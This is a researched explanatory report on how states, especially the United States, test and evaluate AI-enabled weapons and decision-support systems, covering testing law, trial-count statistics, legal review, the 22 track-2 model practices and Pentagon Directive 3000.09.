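# How States Test and Evaluate Military AI Systems

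## Why AI makes military testing harder

Test and evaluation means running a system under set conditions, measuring what it does, and judging whether it is fit for its purpose. Armed forces have long done this with aircraft, missiles and radios, and now have to do it with AI-enabled systems. These are weapons, platforms or software tools in which a learned model does part of the work. A learned model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of rules written by an engineer. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, lists military uses that include surveillance data analysis, target identification, flight planning, cyber defence and autonomous weapons.

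Specialists often use the longer label TEVV, for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Verifying a system means checking that it meets its specification, while validating it means checking that the specification suits the real task. A detector that finds 95% of the tanks in clear photographs may meet its specification and still be useless to a unit whose enemy hides tanks under netting.

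No treaty specifies how states should test military AI systems, and each state decides for itself. A group of American, Chinese, Indian and European experts has agreed on 22 non-binding model practices.

### How a conventional weapon reaches the field

American law and policy set out the traditional testing sequence publicly and in detail. It begins with developmental testing during design, when the manufacturer and government engineers check whether the system meets its technical requirements, for instance whether a missile's seeker locks on at the specified range. According to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, this testing is meant to provide feedback on the design before initial production or deployment. For the largest programmes under developmental test oversight, the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering approves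 the test strategy.

The manufacturer then builds a small first batch, called low-rate initial production, and the weapon goes into operational testing. Ordinary military users operate it in realistic conditions to see whether it works in its mission. Under *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation must approve the test plan and its funding in writing before operational testing of a major programme can begin. The test agency of the army, navy or air force runs the test. The manufacturer's employees may take part only in jobs they would also do in combat, such as maintenance. A study based only on computer simulation or design documents does not satisfy the law.

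When the test ends, the director reports on whether it was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The same report goes to the Secretary of Defense and the defence committees of Congress. *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a guide from DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, explains that the milestone decision authority, the official in charge of the programme's major decisions, may approve full-rate production only after that. The same director oversees separate live-fire tests, which measure how well a combat-ready system survives attack and destroys its targets. The Secretary of Defense ordered staff cuts in the director's office in May 2025, but that December GAO still listed approving test plans among the office's statutory duties.

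This legal requirement applies to mass production rather than use. If the Pentagon sends a major system into operations before the full-rate production decision, Title 10 requires only that the director report as soon as practicable afterwards. This gap matters less for a missile, because a force cannot do much with a handful of early rounds. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so a limit on production restrains it far less. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the instruction that implements the law, partly closes the gap by also requiring an initial operational test to support decisions to field software.

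Major weapon programmes have much longer schedules than software programmes. GAO found in June 2025 that the expected time to deliver a first capability averaged about 12 years across 79 major weapon programmes. Programmes on the Pentagon's software route must deliver a first capability within a year of committing funds, and new capabilities at least annually after that.

### What a learned model changes

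Aircraft testers built up their confidence slowly. The National Academies credit a mix of well-defined tests and long operational use, which taught crews how hardware and software fail, how to recognize the warning signs and how to respond. Engineers could also often trace a fault to a part or a line of code. The code of a neural network, the most common kind of learned model, mostly just multiplies and adds numbers. The network's behavior depends on numbers set during training, so an engineer can learn very little from the code about when the network will fail.

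The training data therefore deserve as much scrutiny as the software. The National Academies distinguish between sound data, in which every sample is a legitimate example of what the system will receive, and complete data, which cover everything it might receive. Completeness is much harder to achieve, because rare events are expensive to record, events that have not happened yet can only be simulated, and gaps in the data are difficult to find. A high score during training carries over to operations only to the extent that the training data represent operational conditions.

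Most of these models return the same output when given the same input. Their results vary in use because of sensor noise, lost data and faulty equipment, which affect every sensing system. According to the National Academies, the distinctive problem is that theory offers little guidance on how a model will respond to degraded input, and that its failures are often brittle, meaning that a small change in the input produces a large and unintuitive change in the output. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, adds that a supplier may deliver a component containing a learned model without the testers knowing. CNAS calls this "hidden AI" and recommends that contracts require suppliers to disclose it.

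A fielded model's performance can change significantly with each new version, so engineers who retrain it must run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check whether what worked before still works. More data usually help, but corrupted data can make the new version worse than the old one. A few systems keep learning during use, so they change even as they are being tested.

An enemy also has every reason to interfere with an AI system. It can poison the data a model learns from, or use paint, decoys and disguise to alter what the sensors detect. Older weapons face countermeasures too, such as flares against heat-seeking missiles, but their owners understand the physics involved. The owner of a learned model may not know its weak points until an attacker or a red team (a group that attacks the system on the owner's behalf) finds them.

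Despite these difficulties, the National Academies committee favored continuous testing over slower, heavier testing. It wanted designers, testers and operators to work together throughout, with testing built into development and carried on after fielding. It warned that treating AI requirements like hardware requirements would cause needless delay, and that a rigid specification could lead a buyer to discard a system that performed better than expected in ways the specification had not foreseen. Continuous testing is a reasonable answer to frequent updates, but it means giving up the single large event at which an independent official signs off. The committee also conceded that testers still struggle to decide which requirements to test a model against, both on its own and inside a larger system.

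### Distribution shift

Developers train a model on one set of data, and militaries then use it on different data. This difference, called distribution shift, explains many cases in which a system passes its tests but fails in the field.

The US Air Force provided an example in 2021. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an article in the trade publication Defense One, reports Major General Daniel Simpson's account of an experimental target-recognition program. The program did well when engineers gave it data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When they gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, its accuracy fell to about 25%, although the program estimated its success rate at 90%.

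The program had not malfunctioned, the targets were still missiles, and a trained analyst would have coped with the new angle. But the angle, the sensor and the number of targets all changed together, so it is unclear which change caused the errors. The episode is also one officer's account of one experiment. The confidence figure may matter more. A model computes its confidence from the same learned parameters as its answer, so when the data drift away from the training set, both can be wrong at once, and an operator who relies on the confidence score gets no warning.

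Such shifts are routine on a battlefield. Armies move from desert to forest, seasons change, and enemies field new vehicles or weld cages onto old ones.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and that the trials are independent of one another. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A tester who has seen no failures, and who wants 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below p, needs enough trials that a system as bad as p would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean run:

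(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For a failure rate of 1%, this is −2.996 divided by −0.01005, or 298.1, so the tester needs 299 trials. For 0.1%, the tester needs 2,995. The number of trials is approximately three divided by p. If one failure occurs, the tester can still reach the same conclusion but needs more trials.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
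|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Even a low failure rate matters when a system is used many times. Software with a 1% failure rate will mislabel about 100 of every 10,000 vehicles. Good systems can also fail the test. A system with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% standard, still has about a one in four chance of failing at least once in 299 trials.

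No air force will fire 299 expensive missiles to test a seeker. A computer can run a model over thousands of stored images in an afternoon, but the results count as separate trials only if the images are independent. Three thousand frames from one flight over one road show the same few vehicles in the same light, so they are worth far fewer than three thousand trials. Running a deterministic model many times on a single image counts as one trial.

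The trials must also resemble the intended use, in the right proportions. If only 30 of the 299 trials took place in fog, 30 successes there rule out only failure rates in fog above roughly 9.5%. Establishing the 1% figure separately for ten kinds of terrain and weather takes 2,990 trials. Testers also have to know the ground truth, the independently established correct answer, or they will mistake failures for successes. Finally, the formula limits the average failure rate over a typical mix of situations, but an enemy who has found a weakness will present that one situation repeatedly.

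A new theatre or a model update alone therefore weakens the old evidence, because the earlier trials tested the system in a different environment or tested a different model. Strictly, the trial count goes back to zero after each change. The Department of Defense instruction is less strict. It calls for follow-on operational tests after modifications, after a visible loss of performance, and when the environment, mission or threat is new, with "more dynamic" follow-on testing for AI-enabled systems. Test agencies must also review previously accepted data if later hardware or software changes may have affected it.

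The instruction also favours Bayesian statistics, which uses earlier results as a starting estimate and revises it with new trials. This can greatly reduce the number of trials needed, but testers must judge how closely the new version resembles the old. When a conventional weapon has a redesigned fin, an engineer can judge this from the drawings. Retraining an AI model can change its behaviour in ways nobody intended, so testers have much less evidence for that judgement.

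Simulation is another way to run more trials, and the Pentagon uses it widely. Its instruction requires testers to check each simulation against real data and state the uncertainty in its results before they rely on it. If a simulator leaves out the effect of dust on a lens, running more trials won't show how the system performs with a dusty lens.

### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

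The same image-recognition model could be used in an autonomous weapon or a decision-support system, and what counts as a failure depends on what the system does with the model's output. Once a person activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A decision-support system recommends targets or actions to a person, who decides.

With an autonomous weapon, a wrong identification can lead directly to a strike, so testers concentrate on the machine's error rate and its behaviour near the limits of its permitted task. Many armed drones do not strike autonomously. Ukrainian drone companies that spoke to Military Times said they always leave the final strike decision to a human operator.

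Decision-support software has spread quickly. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, through Palantir's Maven Smart System in the 2026 campaign against Iran. Errors in such software do harm only if a person accepts them. This makes testing harder because the tester has to measure the human-machine team, including automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The errors may also be difficult to see. Breaking Defense (2025) reported on a trial of AI planning aids in which the faulty plans contained subtle errors, such as failing to allow for the right kind of sensor in particular weather, that only an expert with enough time would notice.

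Testers also do not always have a correct answer to score a system against. They can check whether it identified a tank correctly, but two competent staff officers may disagree about which of three attack plans is best.

### Legal review

A state may also have to establish that it can lawfully use a new weapon before fielding it. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires each party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain, China, Russia, Ukraine and Japan are parties. The United States, India and Israel are not, although American policy and military regulations have long required legal reviews. The article does not prescribe a method, create an inspectorate or require states to publish their findings. It is also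 debatable whether software that only recommends targets is a "means or method of warfare".

Lawyers conducting such a review need facts about what the weapon does, and for a learned model those facts come largely from tests. In *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI*, Callahan (2025) works through the main rules, including distinction, the duty to tell combatants from civilians and military objects from civilian ones. Callahan imagines a surveillance system watching a convoy of identical pickup trucks in a region where both civilians and irregular fighters drive them. A reviewer can judge whether the system is fit for that task only if testers have tried it on thousands of similarly ambiguous scenes. That is about the right number for a failure rate near 0.1%, by the arithmetic above, if the scenes are independent.

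Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and accuracy scores do not measure this. Callahan proposes giving planning software simulated problems and grading whether it suggests a smaller munition or another angle of attack when a school is nearby, and whether it advises against a strike when the harm would be excessive. Callahan works for Scale AI, which sells AI services and has a commercial interest in such benchmarks. The company's joint project with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, gives the idea some support. The project tested well-known language models on foreign-policy crises and found that they recommended escalation more readily for the United States or Britain than for China, Russia or India. Such tests can expose a bias that a buyer would otherwise miss, but they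 cannot certify that a given strike is lawful, because that depends on what a commander knows and intends at the time.

If the legal review relies on measured error rates, it is only as current as the version of the model that testers measured. Callahan therefore wants testing to continue throughout a system's life, and calls a single check before deployment "dangerously insufficient". A state that retrains its targeting software every month would have to decide which new versions differ enough from the last to need a new legal review, and Article 36 sets no threshold for this.

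## The testing practices agreed by American, Chinese, Indian and European experts

American, Chinese, Indian and European experts completed the white paper *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* in December 2024. It sets out 22 model practices for AI-enabled weapons and decision-support systems.

### How the white paper came about

The paper came out of a track 2 dialogue, meaning unofficial talks between experts from different states, often including former officials. *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), a summary of the paper by the think tank CNAS, describes nearly two years of discussion and revision. The participants wanted to find out whether the delegations could agree on how to test weapons with significant AI components. Earlier meetings had brought together American and Chinese academics and former officials,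 and a mixed delegation of Europeans, Asians, Russians and others. Participants had backgrounds in computer science, law, the military, diplomacy, intelligence or business. CNAS does not list Russians among the experts who completed the paper.

CNAS refers readers to INHR, a non-governmental organisation, for the full text. INHR has run a multilateral dialogue since 2018, separate from the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, which had gone through 14 rounds when CISS published *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

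DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes, from participants' accounts, what was probably the same process. The article does not mention INHR or the white paper, but the subject and dates fit, and CNAS (2024) reproduced parts of the article on its site. The meeting took place in May 2024, just after the first official American–Chinese talks on AI in Geneva. The American participants went to Thailand intending to finalise a set of testing standards. They had discussed their plans with Pentagon officials beforehand and were due to report back afterwards.

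One of the experts was Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who had been the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. When he joined the talks around 2020, the participants were working on shared definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. The code may be the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *Code of Conduct for AI-enabled military systems*, a draft that Chinese, American and other experts produced over two years of very similar consultations. Shanahan told DefenseScoop that the American and Chinese sides had been "talking past each other" because they defined lethal autonomous weapons differently. The Chinese side might even translate "system" as "platform". The two sides understood the differences only once both had written their definitions down. The participants then moved on from definitions to testing.

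The dialogue continued after the paper. In September 2025, INHR held an event in Geneva alongside government talks on lethal autonomous weapons. The event notice, *Influence of AI technology and governance developments on the LAWS GGE* (2025), lists speakers including a retired associate professor from China's National Defense University, a member of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, a retired Indian general, and researchers from Denmark and the United States. No government appears to have formally endorsed or rejected the 22 practices.

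An undated, unsigned document, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, sets out the practices at length, lettered A to V. The opening of each practice matches the CNAS summary, except that it uses "TEVV" where CNAS uses "T&E". The document may be a draft, because it lacks the introduction on how AI changes testing that CNAS also summarises. The final version could differ in detail, though probably not in the main point of any practice.

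### Design and development

In a hypothetical case, an army flies small drones over a desert border. Software called a target recogniser labels vehicles in the drones' video as military or civilian, and an operator decides whether to attack. In desert tests, the recogniser mislabelled 2% of vehicles. The army now wants to use the drones on a forested front.

Under practice B, the choice of test methods depends on how well people can interpret the model. Testers can learn little from the recogniser's code, so they have to run it on many examples. Under practice C, the army should have planned for this kind of testing from the start of the design, with developers, testers and soldiers working together until the army retires the system.

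Under Practice A, the data for those tests must come from conditions as close as possible to those of the planned deployment, ideally from the real world. For the drones, this means footage of vehicles under trees, from the height and angle at which the pilots will fly. The experts recognise that such footage may be scarce, because an enemy will try to prevent anyone from collecting it. They therefore allow synthetic data, such as computer-generated images, as a supplement. They also want states to record where the data came from and who has held them, to make it harder for an enemy to insert poisoned images.

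Synthetic data can easily make a system look more accurate than it is. Suppose testers have 60 real forest images and generate another 540. The recogniser labels 533 of the synthetic images correctly, but only 48 of the real ones. Its combined score is 581 out of 600, or 97%, nearly as high as its score in the desert. Its score on the real images is 80%, and because there are only 60 of them, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 88%. Practice A neither limits the share of synthetic data nor requires testers to report the two scores separately.

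Practice F offers some protection by calling for test plans that specify when testers will use simulation, how closely it must resemble reality, and how they will validate it. The army could film a few dozen vehicles in a real forest, rebuild the same scenes in its simulator, and compare the recogniser's errors on the two. If the recogniser makes many more mistakes on the real footage, the simulator is too easy.

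Practice D covers the move to the forest. The experts call for testing before and after deployment, and again before every redeployment to a different operational environment. Later rounds may be narrower than the first. AutoPractices (2025), a research project on military AI, separately called for extensive and ongoing testing.

By the formula in the previous section, 59 independent trials without an error would show with 95% confidence that the forest error rate is below 5%. But a recogniser that kept its 2% desert error rate in the forest would still make at least one error in 59 trials about 70% of the time. The army would do better to run 260 trials and allow up to seven errors, which would give the same confidence that the rate is below 5% and pass a recogniser with a 2% rate about 85% of the time. Practice D leaves all of these choices to the state, including what counts as a different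 environment. A forest in winter, with bare branches and snow on the ground, might need its own tests.

Practice E adds tests for rare and harsh conditions, and for what happens when something goes wrong. Testers should include half-hidden vehicles and rain on the lens, and check that a unit can return to the previous software version if an update performs badly.

Under Practice H, testers should find out whether, and to what extent, people can supervise the system under operational conditions, so that targeting decisions remain theirs. The experts want "complete control" over the OODA loop, a military term for the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. This is a demanding standard. If one operator watches four drones and each flags two vehicles a minute, the operator has 7.5 seconds to check each flag. If shadows and fallen trees in the forest double the number of flags, this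 falls to less than four seconds. The operator could still reject every target in theory, but would have little time to look at any of them. Testing the recogniser alone would not reveal this problem, so the army would have to show real operators realistic forest footage and measure how many of the software's mistakes they catch.

Under practice G, the test plan should also set out how the results will reach the commanders and civilian leaders responsible. A commander who hears only the combined figure of 97% will have a poor idea of what the drones can do.

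Practice J links testing to legal review. Lawyers need separate figures for missed targets and false identifications, because missing a tank is a military problem, while labelling a logging truck as military could lead to an unlawful attack. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a draft under discussion at the intergovernmental talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, includes a legal review of any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. Practice J has no such provision. The draft would not cover these drones if a person makes each decision to attack.

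Language models have a practice of their own, I. Suppose the army adds one that turns the drones' sightings into a written report for the battalion commander. The experts single out three techniques for attention:

- Reinforcement learning with human feedback trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. If the raters preferred confident reports, the model may write confidently about a doubtful sighting.
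- Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. A model that has learned from desert reports may describe a forest badly.
- Retrieval-augmented generation has the model look up documents and use them in its answer. An outdated list of enemy vehicles could then cause errors even though the model itself has not changed, so the army would need to test the document library too.

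Developers must specify "negligible limits" for errors in critical decision-support and weapon-control systems that include generative AI, and testers must assess whether the system stays within them. If the army chose a limit of one seriously wrong report in a thousand, it would need 2,995 independent reports without such an error to show with 95% confidence that the system met the limit. Someone who knew what was in the forest would have to check each report.

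### Deployment

The second group of practices covers systems that are entering use or already in use. Under practice K, testers should examine the whole system as well as its parts. Trees weaken radio signals, so the drones may send blurrier video in the forest than in the desert. If the recogniser runs at the ground station, it will perform worse on this video than on clean laboratory images, even though each component works as specified.

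Practice L calls for a rigorous process to identify, analyse and fix hazards in the new setting before the move. It also covers rules for updating models in the field, including the roles within a tactical unit. For the drones, this would mean deciding who may install a new version of the recogniser and who may ground the fleet if the recogniser starts to mislabel vehicles.

Practice M deals with catastrophic errors, such as mistaking a bus full of evacuees for a troop carrier. The army should plan how to prevent and detect these errors, and how to handle unforeseen ones. It should also have a red team attack the system before deployment. The team might drape netting over a tank or build a plywood decoy. The team should also question the army's assumptions, for instance that civilians have left the area.

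Once the drones are in use, practice N calls for the army to check that they still meet their performance goals, and to act if they don't. Here the experts pay particular attention to systems that keep learning. If each drone adjusts its recogniser whenever an operator accepts or rejects a label, it may soon get better at spotting vehicles under trees. But a unit with 20 drones would then have 20 different recognisers, none quite the one the testers approved. An operator's mistakes would become training data, and an enemy could teach the drones to ignore a certain vehicle by showing them harmless copies of it.

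The experts allow such learning, but test plans must ensure "special care" to limit its harmful effects, especially in high-risk lethal weapons. The simplest way for the army to comply would be to switch off learning in flight, collect the footage, retrain one model at base, and test it before sending it to every drone. This would be somewhat slower than learning in flight. If learning stays on, it is hard to see how the army could follow practice D properly, because the recogniser would have changed again by the time testers finished.

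Practice O extends data management over the system's whole life. Each forest image should carry a record of where, when and from what height the drone took it, and which version of the software it was running. Otherwise nobody will be able to tell later whether errors rose because the season changed or because an update went wrong. An operator's click is also a weak substitute for ground truth, because if the operator accepted a wrong label, the army will store it as correct unless someone checks it against other evidence.

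### Standards, incidents and confidence-building

The remaining practices are meant for governments more than for testers. Governments should draw on civilian and professional standards (P), including those of the engineering association IEEE, and consider what role the United Nations should have (Q). They should discuss with one another what they have learned, and consider training programmes that include lawyers and political experts as well as engineers and soldiers (R).

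Practice S, on accidents, is the most ambitious of these. A former senior American official told DefenseScoop about a role-play in which a faulty algorithm caused a weapon from one fictional country to kill a pilot from another. The participants quickly saw that in a tense relationship like that between the United States and China, neither side would believe that an algorithm was to blame. A state could make that explanation credible only if it had already done a great deal of work on safety standards and transparency.

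The experts therefore suggest that governments and international agencies consider common standards for investigating "high consequence incidents". These might set out:

- which incidents call for an investigation, and whether it should go beyond the state's own jurisdiction
- how investigators get access to classified information, and what they publish
- how the state fixes the problem
- how much it discloses to others.

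If one of the drones attacked a neighbouring state's border patrol, the army would need the video, the recogniser's output, the software version and a log of what the operator saw and did. The neighbour would want to know that the army had found the cause and would ground the drones until it had fixed them. The former official pointed out that China is unlikely to let American accident investigators in. The American participant still thought this part of the guidelines could be practical and make weapons safer.

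The two governments took a step in this direction in September 2026, when the White House announced that they would set up a communication channel for incidents involving "super intelligence" (Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). Lonergan treats the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that may lower the risk of accidental escalation without limiting either side's AI. It has no means of verification or enforcement, and it is unclear whether an ordinary drone's mistake would qualify. A channel lets one state notify another quickly, but practice S concerns what happens after that. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (Godek and Elmgren) proposes regular meetings with a narrow scope, drawing on the two countries' existing consultations about military safety at sea.

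Practice T calls on states to publish parts of their testing procedures. The suggestions include documentation standards, criteria for how rigorous a test must be, the scale for rating the seriousness of accidents, and procedures for legal review, but not test results. The army could announce that it retests its drones before sending them to new terrain, and name the office that signs off, without revealing that the recogniser works poorly under trees. Other states would learn what the army is supposed to test, but not whether it does so or what it finds. The United States already publishes much of this, including the law and the Pentagon instruction on operational testing. The governments' draft text on autonomous weapons only encourages a voluntary exchange of practices on legal review, subject to national security and commercial secrecy.

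Practice U invites governments to consider which practices could become part of a legally or politically binding agreement, and how to enforce it.

The last practice, V, is the precautionary principle. Until states have more experience with military AI, they should approach systems whose effects are unknown or disputed with "caution, pause, and review". The army might let the drones search the forest for a few months before using the recogniser's labels in any attack, and compare those labels with what patrols find. In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN discussions in Geneva, Human Rights Watch gives a reason for such restraint: it believes armed forces are adopting AI faster than they test it. A commander under attack may reply that delay also gets people killed. The principle leaves unclear when caution may end, since states gain much of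 their experience by fielding these systems.

### How much the practices demand

Most of the 22 practices use the word "should", and several only invite governments to "consider" something. Six use "must" in their full text.

| Practice | What must happen | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A | Test data come from conditions as close as possible to those of deployment | Who decides what was possible |
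| C | Testing takes account of how AI differs from traditional software | Which extra tests this requires |
| D | Design plans allow for continual testing | How often, and in what depth |
| I | Developers set negligible error limits for generative AI, and testers check them | How small is negligible |
| N | Test plans ensure special care with systems that learn in use | What care is enough |
| O | Those in charge of data attend to how they manage it | What quality the data must reach |

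An outside inspector would struggle to prove that a state had broken any of these practices. Practice I comes closest to a firm rule, because an inspector could at least ask to see the limit and the test results.

None of the practices sets a numerical threshold. The army could retest its drones in the forest, find that they mislabel one vehicle in five, deploy them anyway, and still claim to have followed practice D. The participants discussed acceptable error rates at one meeting, and the discussion went badly. According to the former official, a Chinese participant suggested a "75% safety level". When the Americans asked whether a 25% risk of an accident was acceptable, the participant asked what the loss would be: "One dead American?" The participant may have been joking. The account comes from only one side and doesn't show why the final paper has no thresholds, but it suggests they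 would have been hard to agree on.

There are also good technical reasons to leave out numerical limits. A 5% error rate might be tolerable in software that sorts reconnaissance photographs but unacceptable in a weapon that fires by itself. CNAS (2025) also warns that technical measures of a system's performance may not correlate directly with its performance in operations, so a system could meet a numerical standard and still fail in the field. But the experts could have required each state to set its own limit in writing before testing any system, as they did for generative AI. This would not have required states to agree on a number, and it would have made it harder for a state to loosen its limit after a bad result.

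The paper is not binding, and its participants had no authority to commit their governments. If a retired Chinese academic accepts a practice, that is weak evidence that the People's Liberation Army follows it. The paper's general wording may also hide disagreements. Two delegations can agree that a system should be robust but have very different acceptable failure rates in mind.

Even so, the paper is useful. It gives officials a text that experts from rival states have already debated, in terms that the American and Chinese sides have learned to translate for each other. Some of this work may reach governments. One participant told DefenseScoop that without track 2 talks, AI would probably not have been on the agenda when Biden and Xi met in 2023. Participants have an interest in believing this, but the Americans among them did brief the Pentagon. The list could also help a smaller armed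 force that has no testing tradition and is buying its first AI-enabled system. The buyer of the forest drones could ask the seller how much of the test footage was real and whether operators took part in the tests.

The lack of enforcement matters less for the first 15 practices, because an army has its own reasons to test. If it sends an untested recogniser into the forest, it will waste munitions and may hit its own vehicles. It has less reason to publish its procedures or open accidents to investigation, because much of the benefit goes to other states while the army bears the risk of exposing its weaknesses.

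## The Pentagon's written rules for testing AI

The Pentagon publishes many of its testing procedures, as practice T recommends, but they do not all have the same force. Title 10 binds the department until Congress changes it. The armed services must also follow directives, instructions and manuals, but the department's leaders issue these and can amend them. Guidebooks and frameworks only give advice. For AI in weapons, the main order is Directive 3000.09. The main advice on developmental testing is in a guidebook of about 140 pages that the Pentagon released in February 2025.

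### The weapons that Directive 3000.09 covers

Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued the directive in 2012. The current version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). According to Breaking Defense, the revision lengthened the text from 15 pages to 24 by adding ethical principles, a flowchart of the decisions officials must make and a working group to oversee the process. It imposed no major new limits on autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that American policy does not prohibit such weapons, although some news reports have said that it does.

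The directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A missile sent against a particular column of enemy tanks is semi-autonomous, while one that searches a valley for any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because a model of tank is not a specific group.

The directive's testing rules apply to semi-autonomous weapons, such as an armed army drone that uses a target recogniser to pick out tanks in video while an operator chooses each target. They do not apply to an unarmed drone that uses the same recogniser only to report tanks to an artillery unit, because the directive leaves out unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. Yet the same mistake by the recogniser could lead to the same wrongful strike in both cases. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole kill chain, the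 sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system, which could bring much more targeting software under the rules.

The directive also leaves out cyber tools and mines. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the directive does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active role in using armed drones.

### What the directive requires of testers

Covered weapons must go through developmental and operational testing whichever purchasing route the Pentagon uses, and whether or not the operational test office oversees the programme. This makes the directive broader than the rules in Title 10, which concern major programmes. A cheap drone that the army buys in a hurry still needs both kinds of test. Testers have to find out whether the weapon:

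- works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures
- completes each attack within the time and area the commander intended, and otherwise breaks off or asks the operator
- withstands cyberattacks
- behaves in ways that nobody anticipated
- lets engineers reprogram its algorithms quickly with new data.

Quick reprogramming is useful when an enemy repaints its tanks, but every retraining produces a new, untested model. The directive therefore requires "appropriate" testing of any change made after the initial operational test, to make sure that critical safety features still work. If a change creates a new operating state, such as a mode in which the drone searches without a radio link, the operational test office can direct additional tests of that state. Retraining the recogniser may not create a new state, because the drone will still search,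 track and wait for approval as before, but it may now mistake tractors for tanks. Officials have to judge how much testing such a change needs.

The directive sets no maximum error rate. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. The definition does not require the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never firing. The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering is responsible for overseeing research on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

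### Senior review and its exemptions

An autonomous weapon also needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering in the first review and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment in the second.

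At the first review, the officials check that the design allows commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also check that the programme has a test plan and a preliminary legal review. At the second review, they look for evidence that operators can use the weapon with appropriate care, for a completed legal review, and for a system to monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use.

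They must also verify that testers have assessed the weapon's performance and reliability under realistic conditions. The text does not specify a result the weapon must reach. It is more definite about reprogramming, since tests must have shown that engineers can correct unintended behaviour in time.

The directive counts a prototype as fielded once a unit has it for operational use, so a service cannot avoid the second review by calling a weapon in combat an experiment. Four groups of weapons do not need senior review:

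- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target only equipment
- weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels, under the same two conditions
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jamming.

These weapons still have to go through the tests. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

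An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. This resembles practice D, which calls for new tests before redeployment to a different environment, but the directive covers more kinds of change. Moving an autonomous drone from desert to forest could require two new approvals if officials consider the difference substantial, but the semi-autonomous drone in the example would need none.

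Outsiders can't tell how consistently the Pentagon applies these rules. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive. Congress should know more, because the Pentagon must send the defence committees a report each year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, according to the Congressional Research Service.

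### The 2026 order to update the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a 90-day deadline of 3 September and called for annual reviews after that. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for tightening the directive's definitions. By early December, apparently no new version had been publicly reported. The law requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about a change within 30 days, but not the public, so the 2023 text is the latest that outsiders can consult.

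Annual reviews suit a technology that changes this quickly, but they mean that a weapon that takes four years to develop could face its second senior review under rules quite different from those of its first. Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the 90-day deadline. In a letter to the Secretary of Defense, he questioned whether the department had analysed how the changes might increase the risks to American troops. He also warned that an enemy could cause accidents by manipulating systems that the Pentagon had fielded in haste.

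A US Senate defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would write the directive's review process into law and set criteria for TEVV. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the bill, which the Senate Armed Services Committee finished drafting on 10 June. Weapons would have to record the data and logic they use to choose targets, and the Pentagon would have to record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in a central repository. The operational test office would be responsible for ensuring that weapons work against adaptive enemies, in the same year that the Pentagon proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds. The House Armed Services Committee's parallel text has sections on reporting AI incidents and updating autonomy policy. Both are committee drafts, and the final act may differ from either.

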